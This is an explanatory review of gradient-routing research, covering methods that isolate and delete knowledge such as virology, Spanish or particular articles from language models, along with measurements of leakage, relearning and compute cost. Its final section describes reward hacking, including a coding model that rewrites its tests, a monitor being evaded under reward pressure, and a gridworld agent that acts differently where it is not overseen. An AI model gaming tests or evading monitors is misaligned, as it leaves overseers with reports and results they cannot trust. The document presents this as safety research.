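Cloud and colleagues began their language-model experiments by training a 20-layer transformer on about 5.9 billion tokens and routing the token "California" to the first coordinate of the residual stream. A transformer's last step compares the residual stream with one vector for each token in its vocabulary, so they could find the tokens whose vectors lay closest to that coordinate. The closest was "California" itself, followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento, with Yosemite, Schwarzenegger and almonds further down the list. Adding a large constant to the coordinate made the model write about California and other states.

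None of these other words had been routed, so the label on one token affected where the model put related ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ordinary language models also give similar vectors to the names of American states. If routing turns the vector for "California" toward a chosen axis, we would expect similar vectors to turn with it, just as rotating the whole residual stream would move them all. The 300 closest tokens on the list also include "villain", "timeout" and "parsed", so the coordinate was not exclusive to geography. Cloud and colleagues did not delete the coordinate and check what the model still knew about California, so they did not test whether the coordinate held all of that knowledge.

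### Expand, route, ablate

Removing a topic requires more than one coordinate. Each transformer layer has an MLP block, a set of neurons that processes each position in the text separately. In Expand-Route-Ablate, the developer adds neurons to some of these blocks, routes gradients from the unwanted material to the new neurons during training, and deletes those neurons afterwards. A short round of fine-tuning on other material then repairs some of the damage from the deletion.

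Cloud and colleagues tested this on the children's stories, with forest stories as the forget set. They trained a model of 28 million parameters on 400,000 stories and added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers. The mask depended on how much more often a word appeared in forest stories than in others. It left the ordinary neurons' gradients unchanged for "the", reduced them to roughly 0.27 of their normal size for "bird", and multiplied them by −0.75 for "tree". Because that last number is negative, the method went beyond routing on labeled stories and trained the weights behind the ordinary neurons to be worse at predicting "tree".

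The experiment varied the share of forest stories that carried a label. The model trained on unlabeled forest stories as though they were ordinary ones, as would happen if a developer's classifier missed them. When any labels were missing, Expand-Route-Ablate raised the loss on forest stories more than data filtering did, both before and after the models were retrained on 64 forest stories. Filtering was the most robust to retraining only when all forest stories were labeled. The post-hoc method RMU produced the highest loss at first, but retraining reversed most of the increase. After a correction for general damage, Expand-Route-Ablate was about as robust as RMU, and combining the two worked better than either alone.

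General damage was a serious problem, and the loss on other stories rose with the amount of data routed. Given an opening about a girl named Lily, the edited model wrote that some characters "found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy", leaving out the word "tree". Given an opening about an oak tree, it produced nearly incoherent text. A model trained without forest stories was ignorant of trees but could still write fluently. It continued the same opening with a story in which the tree was a shiny character named Bob.

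Another doubt concerns the negative mask, which trains the ordinary neurons to make "tree" less likely while the new neurons learn to make it more likely. Deleting the new neurons could therefore raise the loss on forest stories even if nothing had been localized. Cloud and colleagues had the same concern and compared the edited and filtered models word by word. On average, the edited model did worse than the filtered model on words in forest stories that had *not* been routed, and better on those that had. Suppression of the routed words alone should have produced the opposite pattern. They describe these measurements as preliminary. A control model with the same extra neurons but no routing performed almost as well after those neurons were deleted.

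The larger test removed virology from a 0.7-billion-parameter model trained on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text, with some virology papers mixed in. This time the labels were just 20 tokens, including "virus", "vaccine", "RNA" and "COVID". The method routed the gradients from these tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers.

Deleting those neurons at first raised the loss more on general text (by 1.939) than on virology (by 1.687). Cloud and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on general text for 32 steps, and after that on two virology examples for 20 steps. At the end, the loss was 0.182 above its original value on virology and 0.032 above it on general text, which means that the probability the model gave to the correct next token was typically about 17% lower on virology and 3% lower on general text. The virology increase was almost the same (0.171) when the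 20 routed tokens were left out of the measurement, so the model had also become worse at predicting other tokens in virology text.

However, the retraining used about 4,000 different passages of general text but only two virology examples, repeated many times. After a reader pointed this out, Cloud and colleagues repeated the test with a single mixture like the original training data. The loss on general text returned almost to its old value, while the loss on virology stayed about 0.1 above its old value. The effect is real but modest, since a model that knew no virology would have a much higher loss on virology text.

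### Absorption

Both language experiments affected material that nobody had labeled. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption and propose an explanation in three steps:

1. Routing the labeled examples creates features in the reserved part that are useful for a broader topic.
2. Those features are also active on related examples without labels, where they help the model predict and so reduce its error.
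3. With less error left to correct, the rest of the network has less reason to learn the same features.

Some arithmetic makes this concrete. Suppose the model's skill at forest stories is the sum of a contribution r from the reserved part and a contribution o from the ordinary part, and that the loss is lowest when r + o = 1. Labeled stories raise only r, while unlabeled ones raise both. If a share p of the stories carries a label, o grows at 1 − p times the speed of r, and learning stops when the sum reaches 1. This gives

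o = (1 − p)/(2 − p),

or one third when half the stories are labeled. Under data filtering, o would eventually reach 1, because the unlabeled half would train a network in which nothing else reduced the error.

The reserved part can have an even greater advantage in networks with several layers. If each contribution is the product of two weights, the gradient of each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the part with the larger contribution also learns faster. When both contributions start at 0.01 and half the stories are labeled, the ordinary part's contribution ends up below 0.1. Real networks are far more complicated, but this suggests why a small head start could be enough.

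The second step requires the reserved part to be active on unlabeled examples. Cloud and colleagues tested this indirectly with DEMix, an older design that gives each layer two separate MLP blocks, called experts, and runs only one at a time. Labeled forest stories went to the forest expert and everything else went to the general expert. On an unlabeled forest story, the forest expert was switched off and could not reduce the error, so the general expert learned about forests. Unless every forest story was labeled, deleting the forest expert lowered the loss on forest stories, because the general expert had seen much more text and was better at them.

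This comparison and the advantage over filtering when labels were missing are the best evidence for absorption in the original experiments. The California result could have a simpler explanation, and the negative mask makes the stories result harder to interpret. The gridworld agent is also evidence, since labels on a small share of its episodes were enough to separate two behaviors. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a forum post on the method, says that unlabeled examples take the path of least resistance and that routing can tolerate 40 to 50% missing labels.

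Absorption probably has to begin while the model is still learning the topic. Cloud and colleagues also tried using Expand-Route-Ablate to fine-tune trained models to forget, but could not get it to work. Once a model is trained, the knowledge is already stored in the ordinary part, and there is no error left for the reserved part to reduce.

### Masking parameters instead of activations

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version of gradient routing called Selective Gradient Masking, which fixes two weaknesses of the original. First, in the example with two neurons, the ordinary neuron's outgoing weight kept learning from labeled examples. Second, a mask on activations also affects earlier layers, which receive only the part of the gradient that passes through the reserved neurons and so learn from a distorted signal.

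Selective Gradient Masking runs the whole backward pass as usual, then sets the gradients of the ordinary parameters to zero before the optimizer uses them. In the example, both of the ordinary neuron's weights would stay at 0.5, and any reserved parameters in earlier layers would still receive their full gradient. Because this is less disruptive, Shilov and colleagues could reserve some neurons and an attention head in every layer instead of in only a few layers.

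They also prepare the model for the deletion. On some text that is confidently labeled as harmless, they set the reserved parameters to zero in the forward pass, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Training therefore treats three kinds of data differently:

| Data | Forward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the target topic | Whole network | Reserved only |
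| Unlabeled | Whole network | All |
| Confidently labeled as something else | Reserved part set to zero | Ordinary only |

Most of the harmless text stays in the unlabeled group. In the two main experiments, 25% of it went into the third group in one and 10% in the other. If an example of the target topic ended up in the third group by mistake, the ordinary parameters would have to learn it alone, as in DEMix.

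In the first of these experiments, Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 64 million parameters on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing the Spanish. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish, and varied the share of Spanish text left unlabeled. At every share, the new method preserved English better and removed Spanish more thoroughly than the original form of gradient routing.

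Masking also removed more Spanish than filtering whenever some Spanish was unlabeled. With 1% unlabeled, the model was almost as poor at Spanish as it would have been with a perfect filter. Its English was slightly worse, at about the level that a model trained with a 99% effective filter had reached after 80% of its training. When the classifier found all the Spanish, filtering removed it just as well and used less compute, so the case for masking depends on incomplete labels.

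Deleting parameters can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to some tokens, which raises the loss even if the model still has the knowledge. In these comparisons, Shilov and colleagues therefore gave each model a trained correction, one number per token in the vocabulary, to recover as much performance as this simple adjustment could before they measured the loss. The original experiments did not include this step.

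### Leakage

Even with absorption, the ordinary parameters learn something from unlabeled Spanish. Shilov and colleagues call this leakage and measure it by comparison with ordinary training. They train a series of normal models on the English text plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and record how well each one predicts Spanish. They then find the amount of Spanish that would make a normal model as good at it as the masked model is after deletion:

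leakage = (Spanish tokens a normal model would need) / (unlabeled Spanish tokens the masked model saw)

By this definition, filtering always has a leakage of 1, because a filtered model learns normally from everything the filter misses. In one run with masking, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabeled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was about 0.007. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 for unlabeled shares of up to 40%.

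Leakage also fell with size across four models from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If this continued, masking would become more reliable as models grow, while filtering might become less reliable, since larger models can learn more from the few examples that a filter misses. But these models are all tiny, and the next section discusses later projects that use much larger ones, including *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). The leakage figures also leave out the correction for absurdly low probabilities, so they may be too optimistic.

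A more fundamental limit is that the unlabeled Spanish was a random sample, so for every unlabeled story the model had seen many similar ones with labels. A real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as dangerous information in unfamiliar wording. Features learned from the labeled text may be of little use on such text, and then the ordinary parameters would have to learn it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) also distinguishes random label noise from systematic blind spots.

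Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly. They took a model trained with perfect labels, gave it Spanish and English test stories with no masking, and measured how strongly each story would update each part of the model, dividing the size of the part's gradient by the size of its parameters. Spanish stories produced far larger relative updates in the reserved part than English stories did.

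The difference was much smaller in the ordinary part, where English produced only slightly larger updates than Spanish. This seems to conflict with the low leakage, because unlabeled Spanish would still change the ordinary parameters substantially. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, but they didn't measure direction. The test also used a fully trained model, so it shows that specialization sustains itself once it exists but provides less evidence about how it starts.

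### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

The most realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own topic classifier labeled 3.7% of the text as biology. These labels are imperfect, since an article on medicine or chemistry can contain a lot of biology. In each layer, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. They compared the result with two ways of filtering the training data, a weak filter that removed biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

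Each loss was converted into a compute penalty, which is easier to interpret. A penalty of 38% means ordinary training on unfiltered text would have reached the same loss with 38% less compute. The goal is a high penalty on biology and a low penalty on everything else.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
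| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology and kept more medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the strict filter did. Its penalty on general knowledge was about 6%, or 5% by another figure in the same paper. The filtered models have negative penalties because they used the same total compute on the remaining text, and so trained longer on general subjects. The original form of gradient routing had a far larger penalty. Its final losses were similar to those a weakly filtered model reached after only 20% of training.

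The higher loss on biology was spread over many tokens rather than concentrated in a few extreme failures, which suggests that the model had lost knowledge across biology. Repeating the experiment with military topics gave similar results. But these experiments only measure how well a model predicts encyclopedia text. Models this small do too poorly on tests of dangerous capabilities for those tests to be informative.

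The model was already bad at biology before the deletion, with a penalty of 85%. It had therefore never learned much of the missing biology, perhaps because one attention head and 64 neurons per layer were too few. This matters if a developer wants to keep the complete model for trusted biologists and release the edited one to everyone else. Shilov and colleagues tried a looser variant with 256 reserved neurons per layer, in which biology text could also update the word embeddings and the outgoing weights of the MLP blocks. The penalty on biology was then 30% before deletion and 88% after. The complete model was much more useful, but the edited one kept more biology than either filtered model.

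Finally, they tested relearning by fine-tuning every parameter on an equal mixture of biology and other text until the model matched the unfiltered one on biology. The model treated with RMU needed 13 million biology tokens. The models trained with Selective Gradient Masking and with strict filtering each needed 92 million, about seven times as many, and the model trained with weak filtering needed 85 million. The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens, so these three models needed roughly two thirds as much biology text to relearn the subject as the original training used.

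Part of that resistance could have come from general damage, since the masked model was slightly worse at everything. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when their general knowledge was no better than the masked model's. In that comparison, the masked model took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one. But its loss on biology fell faster at the start, which suggests that the deletion removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

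## Does isolation hold in larger models, and what does it cost?

The tests of Selective Gradient Masking used models with at most 254 million parameters, far fewer than commercial language models have. Researchers at the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, have since trained models with up to 5 billion parameters using a descendant of the method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues describe it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They want to control access to knowledge as well as delete it. A developer could switch a virology module on for a vetted biosecurity lab and leave it off for everyone else, without training two models.

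### One module for each restricted subject

GRAM places several small MLP blocks, the auxiliary modules, beside the ordinary MLP block in every layer. The layer's output is the sum of whichever blocks are switched on:

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂·E₂(h_in) + … + m_N·E_N(h_in)

E₁ is the ordinary block, which always runs. E₂ to E_N are the modules, one for each restricted domain, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. A module is typically about a tenth as wide as the ordinary block. All weights outside the modules, including those in the attention heads and word embeddings, are general weights, which every configuration shares. In GRAM, the label on the data determines which modules run during training, and the developer decides afterwards. A mixture-of-experts model instead uses a trained router to choose which blocks process each token.

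A batch of virology text runs through the ordinary block and the virology module together, and the module always learns from it. Three settings control the rest:

- Auxiliary spread is the probability that the general weights also learn from a restricted batch.
- Core robustness is the probability that a random module joins in on a batch of general text, so that the model copes with general text whichever modules are on.
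- The auxiliary factor sets how often restricted text appears in training, compared with its natural frequency.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the simplest case, in which restricted text never updates the general weights. But its main experiment on real data used a spread of 0.5 and a factor of 3 for most domains. For virology, this means three times as many batches, half of which update the general weights, so those weights receive about 1.5 times as many virology updates as in ordinary training. Keeping the text away from the general weights therefore can't fully explain any isolation. Absorption probably plays a part, because the module learns from twice as many of these batches as the general weights do, although Roland and colleagues acknowledge they did not investigate it directly.

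### Measuring loss in units of compute

Differences in loss are hard to compare across domains and model sizes, so Roland and colleagues convert each loss into a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data and record its loss on each domain throughout training. Another model's compute ratio on a domain is the fraction of that training run the ordinary model needed to reach the same loss.

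Suppose the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps, and its loss on virology is 2.68 at step 50,000 and 2.50 at the end. A model that has a virology loss of 2.68 with its virology module switched off has a compute ratio of 0.5. The compute penalty in the Wikipedia experiments was essentially 1 minus this ratio.

The ratio on a removed subject cannot reach 0, because a model learns a good deal about predicting virology papers from general text alone. The realistic target is the ratio of a model that never trained on those papers.

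The first test used a model with 26 million parameters and 2 million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics had their own modules: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained five models on filtered data, one without any of the four topics and four with only one of them each. GRAM's average ratios were 0.94 on general stories, 0.95 on topics it was supposed to keep and 0.77 on topics it was supposed to lose. The filtered models' ratios were 0.96, 0.96 and 0.78.

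How much disappeared depended mainly on the topic. With every module off, GRAM's ratio was 0.61 on deadlines, 0.69 on aliens and 0.90 on bygone eras. The filtered model without the four topics had similar ratios of 0.64, 0.69 and 0.90. A model can evidently learn most of what it needs for a story set in the past from other stories, and deleting a module can't remove that.

GRAM remained fluent without its alien module. Given an opening in which a boy named Samuel wakes to a strange whirring sound, the ordinary model continued with a spaceship and a green alien, while the edited model wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

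In the story model, raising the spread also improved performance on general stories but weakened isolation. With the spread at 0, the ratio was 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on removed topics. With the spread at 1, when the general weights learn from everything, the ratios were 0.97 and 0.89, and brief fine-tuning on the removed topics raised the second to 0.97. Absorption alone therefore gives weak isolation, so withholding some of the updates matters. Core robustness also needs a middle value. At 0, switching on a module lowered the ratio on general stories from 0.98 to 0.87, because the modules had never run on such text. At 1, the ratio fell to 0.79 when all the modules were off, because the model had come to rely on them.

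### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The models in the main experiment had 800 million parameters and trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four restricted domains. Three of these domains were research papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. The fourth was code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a specialized codebase. The general data included papers on other subjects in the same format, so that a model without the modules would still have learned that format.

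Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering and with two alternatives that require less compute. The first, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds small trainable matrices to a model whose other weights stay fixed. They trained a model on general text alone, then fitted a separate, removable LoRA adapter to each restricted domain. The second, MaxEnt, is an unlearning method applied after training that teaches the model to be as uncertain as possible about the restricted text.

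The table gives compute ratios from the *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* project page. Each ratio is an average over five configurations, one with no restricted domain and four with one restricted domain each. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each removed domain and kept the best result.

| Method | General text | Kept domains | Removed domains | Removed domains after relearning |
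|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five models) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtering, then LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt looked best before the relearning test, but relearning undid most of its effect. GRAM resisted relearning far better than MaxEnt, though slightly less well than filtering or LoRA. GRAM also did better than filtering on the kept domains, possibly in part because the auxiliary factor exposed it to the restricted text more often.

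The ratios behind these averages vary widely by domain. With only the virology module on, GRAM's ratio was 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. The model lost nearly all its ability in Lisp but still predicted cybersecurity papers as well as an ordinary model does about three quarters of the way through training. The LoRA version did almost as well on those papers, with a ratio of 0.72, even though its base model was not trained on them. Models can apparently learn most of what helps them predict cybersecurity papers from general text and code, so neither GRAM nor filtering can remove it without also giving up part of the general data.

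These results also give a developer with good labels little reason to prefer GRAM to LoRA. An early abstract of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, which describes a mixture-of-experts version of GRAM, reported that this version preserved capabilities better than LoRA. In later experiments, which used a better data mix for LoRA, the two performed about equally. In models of 100 million parameters, GRAM also performed about the same whether its modules were small MLP blocks or LoRA adapters.

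### Several modules at once, and missing labels

GRAM and LoRA differ more when a user needs several restricted subjects. Four modules can be combined in 16 ways, but in this experiment GRAM never trained with more than one module on. When Roland and colleagues switched on all four in the 800-million-parameter model, GRAM's ratio on virology was 0.95, compared with 0.99 when only the virology module was on. Summing all four LoRA adapters lowered the ratio from 0.95 to 0.78 on virology and from 0.95 to 0.76 on general text.

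GRAM's ratio on general text still fell from 0.96 to 0.90, so a customer with access to every module would get a model somewhat worse at general tasks than a customer with access to only one. The researchers also tried partial access, multiplying one module's output by a number between 0 and 1. Performance on the module's subject rose smoothly with that number, while performance on general text stayed flat.

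The other difference appears when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels and trained 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabeled text as general text, while GRAM ran every module on it and updated all parameters. With all four subjects removed, GRAM's average ratio on them was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA.

This agrees with the earlier findings on unlabeled forest stories and Spanish text, but GRAM's advantage narrowed considerably after fine-tuning on the removed domains. Its ratio rose to 0.76, while the filtered model's stayed at 0.85. Some of the knowledge from unlabeled text evidently remained in the general weights, or could be restored with a little training. To work well, this version also needed modules about an eighth of their usual size. The labels were again missing at random, not systematically.

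### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The scaling experiment covered seven model sizes, four of which are shown in the table. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the restricted text was always 1% the size of the general text. Each cell gives the compute ratio for filtering, followed by the ratio for GRAM.

| Parameters | General text | Removed domains | Removed domains after relearning |
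|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 1.05 / 1.09 |
| 400 million | 0.94 / 0.91 | 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.66 / 0.72 |
| 2 billion | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.43 / 0.43 | 0.47 / 0.50 |
| 5 billion | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.42 / 0.42 | 0.45 / 0.45 |

GRAM stayed close to filtering at every model size, and both methods removed more as models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model spends most of its training on general features of language, which it can learn from any text. A larger model goes on to learn specialized material, which a model without the module lacks.

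All of these configurations kept virology and removed the other three domains, so they don't measure how well virology was removed. Lisp was easy to remove, but it can't explain the whole trend. Between 800 million and 5 billion parameters, GRAM's average ratio over the three removed domains fell from 0.494 to 0.420, a total drop of 0.22 across the three. Its ratio on Lisp was already down to 0.07 at 800 million, so Lisp can account for at most 0.07 of that drop. The ratios for cybersecurity and nuclear physics must have fallen by a combined total of at least 0.15.

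The results for the two largest sizes come from one training run each. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model, which was supposed to keep its virology ability, was unexpectedly much better at virology than the ordinary model, with a ratio of 1.51. The researchers attribute this to a change in how that run added up gradients. In smaller models, updates from general text had diluted the modules' training, and a higher auxiliary factor made up for it. The largest run fixed the dilution but kept the high factor. The researchers expect that a lower factor would have brought the ratio back to about 1, but they didn't repeat the run.

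The last column of the table is weaker evidence of safety in larger models than it appears, because the fine-tuning budget was the same half-million tokens per domain at every size. That was about 22% of the domain's original training text at 50 million parameters, but only about 0.2% at 5 billion. Larger models may be harder to restore with a fixed amount of text, which helps if an attacker has only a few papers, but the experiment doesn't show what an attacker with a large library could do. Shilov and colleagues trained their edited model on tens of millions of tokens, and it eventually recovered its biology knowledge.

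Roland and colleagues point out that even as the compute ratio falls, larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. At 5 billion parameters, a ratio of 0.42 means that the edited model does as well on the removed domains as an ordinary 5-billion-parameter model trained on about 42 billion tokens. The smallest model in the experiment was trained on only 1 billion. If the danger begins at some fixed level of skill, a large model could pass it even with the module deleted. The experiments measured only how well models predict text, so they don't show how well any of these models would do on an actual dangerous task.

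### Relearning, post-training and knowledge in the prompt

GRAM is meant to approximate filtering, so it probably shares filtering's weaknesses. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers protein models, which developers often release for anyone to download and modify. It found that filtering was effective and selective, but that its effects might not survive fine-tuning.

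After pretraining, developers also train commercial models to follow instructions and behave as assistants. Roland and colleagues did not test whether isolation holds after this training. A single answer in the instruction data can mix general and restricted knowledge, and a developer would need to label such answers or treat them as unlabeled.

Results from a related method are somewhat encouraging. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts of a mixture-of-experts model, then fine-tunes the model in the standard way on 250 million tokens. With those experts removed, the model scored lower on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge than any usable model from the competing unlearning methods. Several of the competitors had scored equally low before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning brought their scores back close to the original model's.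 The paper attributes the difference to the router, which also sends related text to the removable experts during fine-tuning, so removing them removes whatever the model relearns. GRAM has no router, so it would have to rely on its labels to isolate relearned knowledge.

Even after knowledge is completely removed from a model, the model could regain it by working it out or learning it from a long prompt. A reader of the Roland and colleagues forum post asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can do this. Someone replied that it would, because the user of a closed model would have to put large amounts of virology in the prompt, where the developer could notice it, and processing all that text takes compute. The developer wouldn't see these prompts if people ran the model on their own computers.

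### A set of neurons for every article

GRAM works with a small number of broad subjects. But a publisher or a private person may want a developer to remove one document among millions, and a separate module for each document would make the model enormous. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) describe models, called NULLs, in which millions of sources share one pool of neurons.

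In each MLP layer of their Wikipedia model, 500 shared neurons are active on all text. Another 8,000 neurons, called sinks, form the pool, and each article activates only 100 of them. The article's title serves as the seed for a pseudo-random number generator, which always picks the same 100. Each sink of one article has a 100/8,000 chance of also belonging to another given article, so two articles share

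100 × 100/8,000 = 1.25

sinks on average, and about 28% of pairs share none. With roughly 6 million articles, each sink serves about 75,000 of them. No neuron belongs to a single article, and only the combination of 100 is specific to it.

Training does not block any gradients, so training on an article updates both its sinks and the shared neurons. According to Ghosal and colleagues, the knowledge separates because of interference. They take this idea from memorization sinks, an earlier architecture that did not link sinks to particular sources.

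Suppose only one article gives the birthplace of a minor painter. Before training returns to that article, text from all the other articles changes the shared neurons, while each sink changes only with the 75,000 articles that use it. The sinks therefore retain more of what they learned about the painter. Soon they predict the birthplace well enough to leave little error for the shared neurons to correct, and any trace of the fact in the shared neurons fades. When a fact appears in many articles, those articles use different sinks but the same shared neurons, so the shared neurons are trained on the fact repeatedly and retain it.

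Ghosal and colleagues tested isolation in a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on about 32 billion tokens in seven passes through Wikipedia. To remove an article, they switched off its sinks and switched on those of the most similar other article. They measured a truth ratio, which is the probability of the correct answer to a question divided by the average probability of plausible wrong answers. They counted the model as knowing a fact if the ratio was above 1.

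Removing an article left facts that occur in several articles largely unaffected. For facts found only in the removed article, most truth ratios fell to nearly zero. The exceptions were mostly facts that a model retrained without the article could also infer. On average, NULLs matched the retrained model for every kind of fact. Two post-hoc methods damaged shared facts about as fast as they removed the target.

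A second model was trained on ordinary web text and the seven Harry Potter books. The web text was divided into 5,000 clusters of similar documents, and the books formed one more cluster. Given the opening sentence of the first book, the model continued with Hogwarts and Madame Maxime when the books' sinks were on, and with a city council when they were off. With the sinks off, its loss on the books matched that of a model trained without them, and prompts optimized to extract the text were no more successful than on that model. It also relearned the books about as quickly as that model learned them, whereas ten steps of fine-tuning reversed the effect of a method applied after training.

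All these tests left the sinks' weights in place, so someone with a copy of the model, its generator and an article's title could work out which sinks to switch back on. Permanently setting an article's 100 sinks to zero would prevent this, but every other article would lose 1.25 sinks on average. Each deletion removes a random 1.25% of the pool, so deleting 55 articles would destroy about half of it. A developer who expected frequent deletion requests would have to switch sinks off without deleting them or use a much larger pool.

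The design also fits copyright and privacy better than dangerous knowledge. If each virology paper were its own source, a technique described in dozens of papers would look like shared knowledge, and the shared neurons would learn it. To prevent this, the developer would have to group those papers into one source before training. At deployment, the model activates only the sinks of the source most similar to the prompt, so when a question draws on two articles, the model can use the specific knowledge from only one.

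### Would developers accept the cost?

Critics of gradient routing doubt that developers will ever use it in their most capable models. An ordinary network can use any parameter for any task, and reserving some parameters for one subject gives up part of that flexibility. They argue that modular networks, which researchers have proposed for years, never caught on because a single combined network performs better. One early reader of Cloud and colleagues' work wasn't sure that the penalty for using such techniques could ever fall below a factor of ten.

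The measured penalty is now far below that. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's ratio on general text was 0.96, so it wasted about 4% of the training compute. Filtering wasted about 2%. At 800 million parameters with all four modules on, the penalty was about 10%. The four modules also increase the number of parameters a developer has to store by about a quarter, although a configuration with one module runs only about 6% more parameters than the ordinary model. NULLs averaged 0.560 on four standard benchmarks, compared with 0.555 for an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. The similar scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because both models were only slightly above chance on at least one of the benchmarks.

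Whether 4% is a lot depends on the alternative. GRAM costs far less than training five filtered models, which costs five times as much as training one, or training all sixteen combinations of four subjects, which costs sixteen times as much. But a developer who wants only one restricted model and has good labels can filter the data instead, and one who wants to add back a single subject can use LoRA at about the same cost as GRAM. The case for GRAM is strongest when many labels are missing or users need several restricted subjects together. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* also bases its argument largely on the problem of imperfect labels.

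The objection is more convincing about engineering. GRAM needs a separate optimizer for each module, its settings interact, and one change in how training combined gradients disrupted the largest run. Roland and colleagues concede that developers may prefer to avoid this complexity. It is also uncertain whether the cost would stay near 4% in models trained on hundreds of times as much text.

No developer appears to have reported using such a method in a production model. Anthropic states that it has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and that "we're not sure it ever will be." It has tried to limit dangerous skills during training in other ways. ITPro quotes the company as having "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7, without naming a method. Some developers, including OpenAI for its open GPT-OSS models, report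 filtering their training data for safety, but according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, none of them describe how. In November 2026, *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* was still proposing GRAM-like routing in mixture-of-experts models.

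## Can an unwanted behavior be isolated during reinforcement learning?

A developer can label virology papers and Spanish stories before training starts because they are fixed bodies of text. Reward hacking mostly develops later, during reinforcement learning, when the model attempts tasks, a reward function scores each attempt, and updates make high-scoring attempts more likely. For example, a coding model might get a perfect score by rewriting the tests its program has to pass.

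An unwanted behavior is harder to isolate than a subject because the model produces its own training data. A filter that misses 1% of the Spanish stories keeps missing 1%, but when a monitor misses one kind of hack, the model is rewarded for it and tries it more often, so that hack can come to dominate the data. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor that works well early in training may miss most hacking later.

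The usual way to use a monitor is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every attempt it flags. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds and earns a reward of 1 with probability q. A hack always earns 1, but the monitor catches it with probability d and imposes a penalty P. Hacking pays whenever

1 − dP > q.

If the monitor catches a hack at least sometimes, a large enough penalty makes hacking earn less reward on average than not hacking, but if the monitor never catches it (d = 0), no penalty helps. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) uses an incentive analysis to argue that more training can make a model better at evading an imperfect monitor. Gradient routing instead uses the monitor's labels to determine where in the network the model learns a hack, and leaves the reward unchanged.

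### Two goals in a gridworld

Cloud and colleagues first tried to isolate an unwanted behavior during reinforcement learning in 2024, with a very small agent on a five-by-five grid. The grid contains a diamond and a ghost in random positions, and an episode ends when the agent reaches either one or has taken 32 steps. The developer wants the agent to go to the diamond but can't always see which one it reached. For each episode, the diamond's square and the ghost's square are each randomly placed under oversight with probability p. If the agent ends on a square without oversight, the developer learns only that it reached one of the two. The agent can see which squares are under oversight.

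One baseline used only rewards. The agent received −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching anything else. It learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to go to other ghosts whenever they were closer than the diamond.

For gradient routing, the agent had two expert networks and a gate γ that mixed their outputs:

output = γ · (diamond expert) + (1 − γ) · (ghost expert)

Reaching either square earned a reward of 1, so the agent gained nothing by treating squares under oversight differently. When the outcome was visible, only the matching expert learned from the episode, and an extra loss term trained the gate to favor that expert. All other episodes updated the whole network as usual. After training, Cloud and colleagues fixed γ at 1, which switched off the ghost expert.

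The resulting agent went for diamonds even where nobody could have checked. It was still useful with only 1% oversight, and with 5% it did about as well as the alternatives did with 30%. Discarding every episode with an unknown outcome failed below 40% oversight, no matter how long training continued, because the remaining episodes were not a random sample. Cloud and colleagues also tried an idealized filter that had access to every outcome and kept a random 10% of episodes. It needed three to four times as many training steps as routing to reach the same performance.

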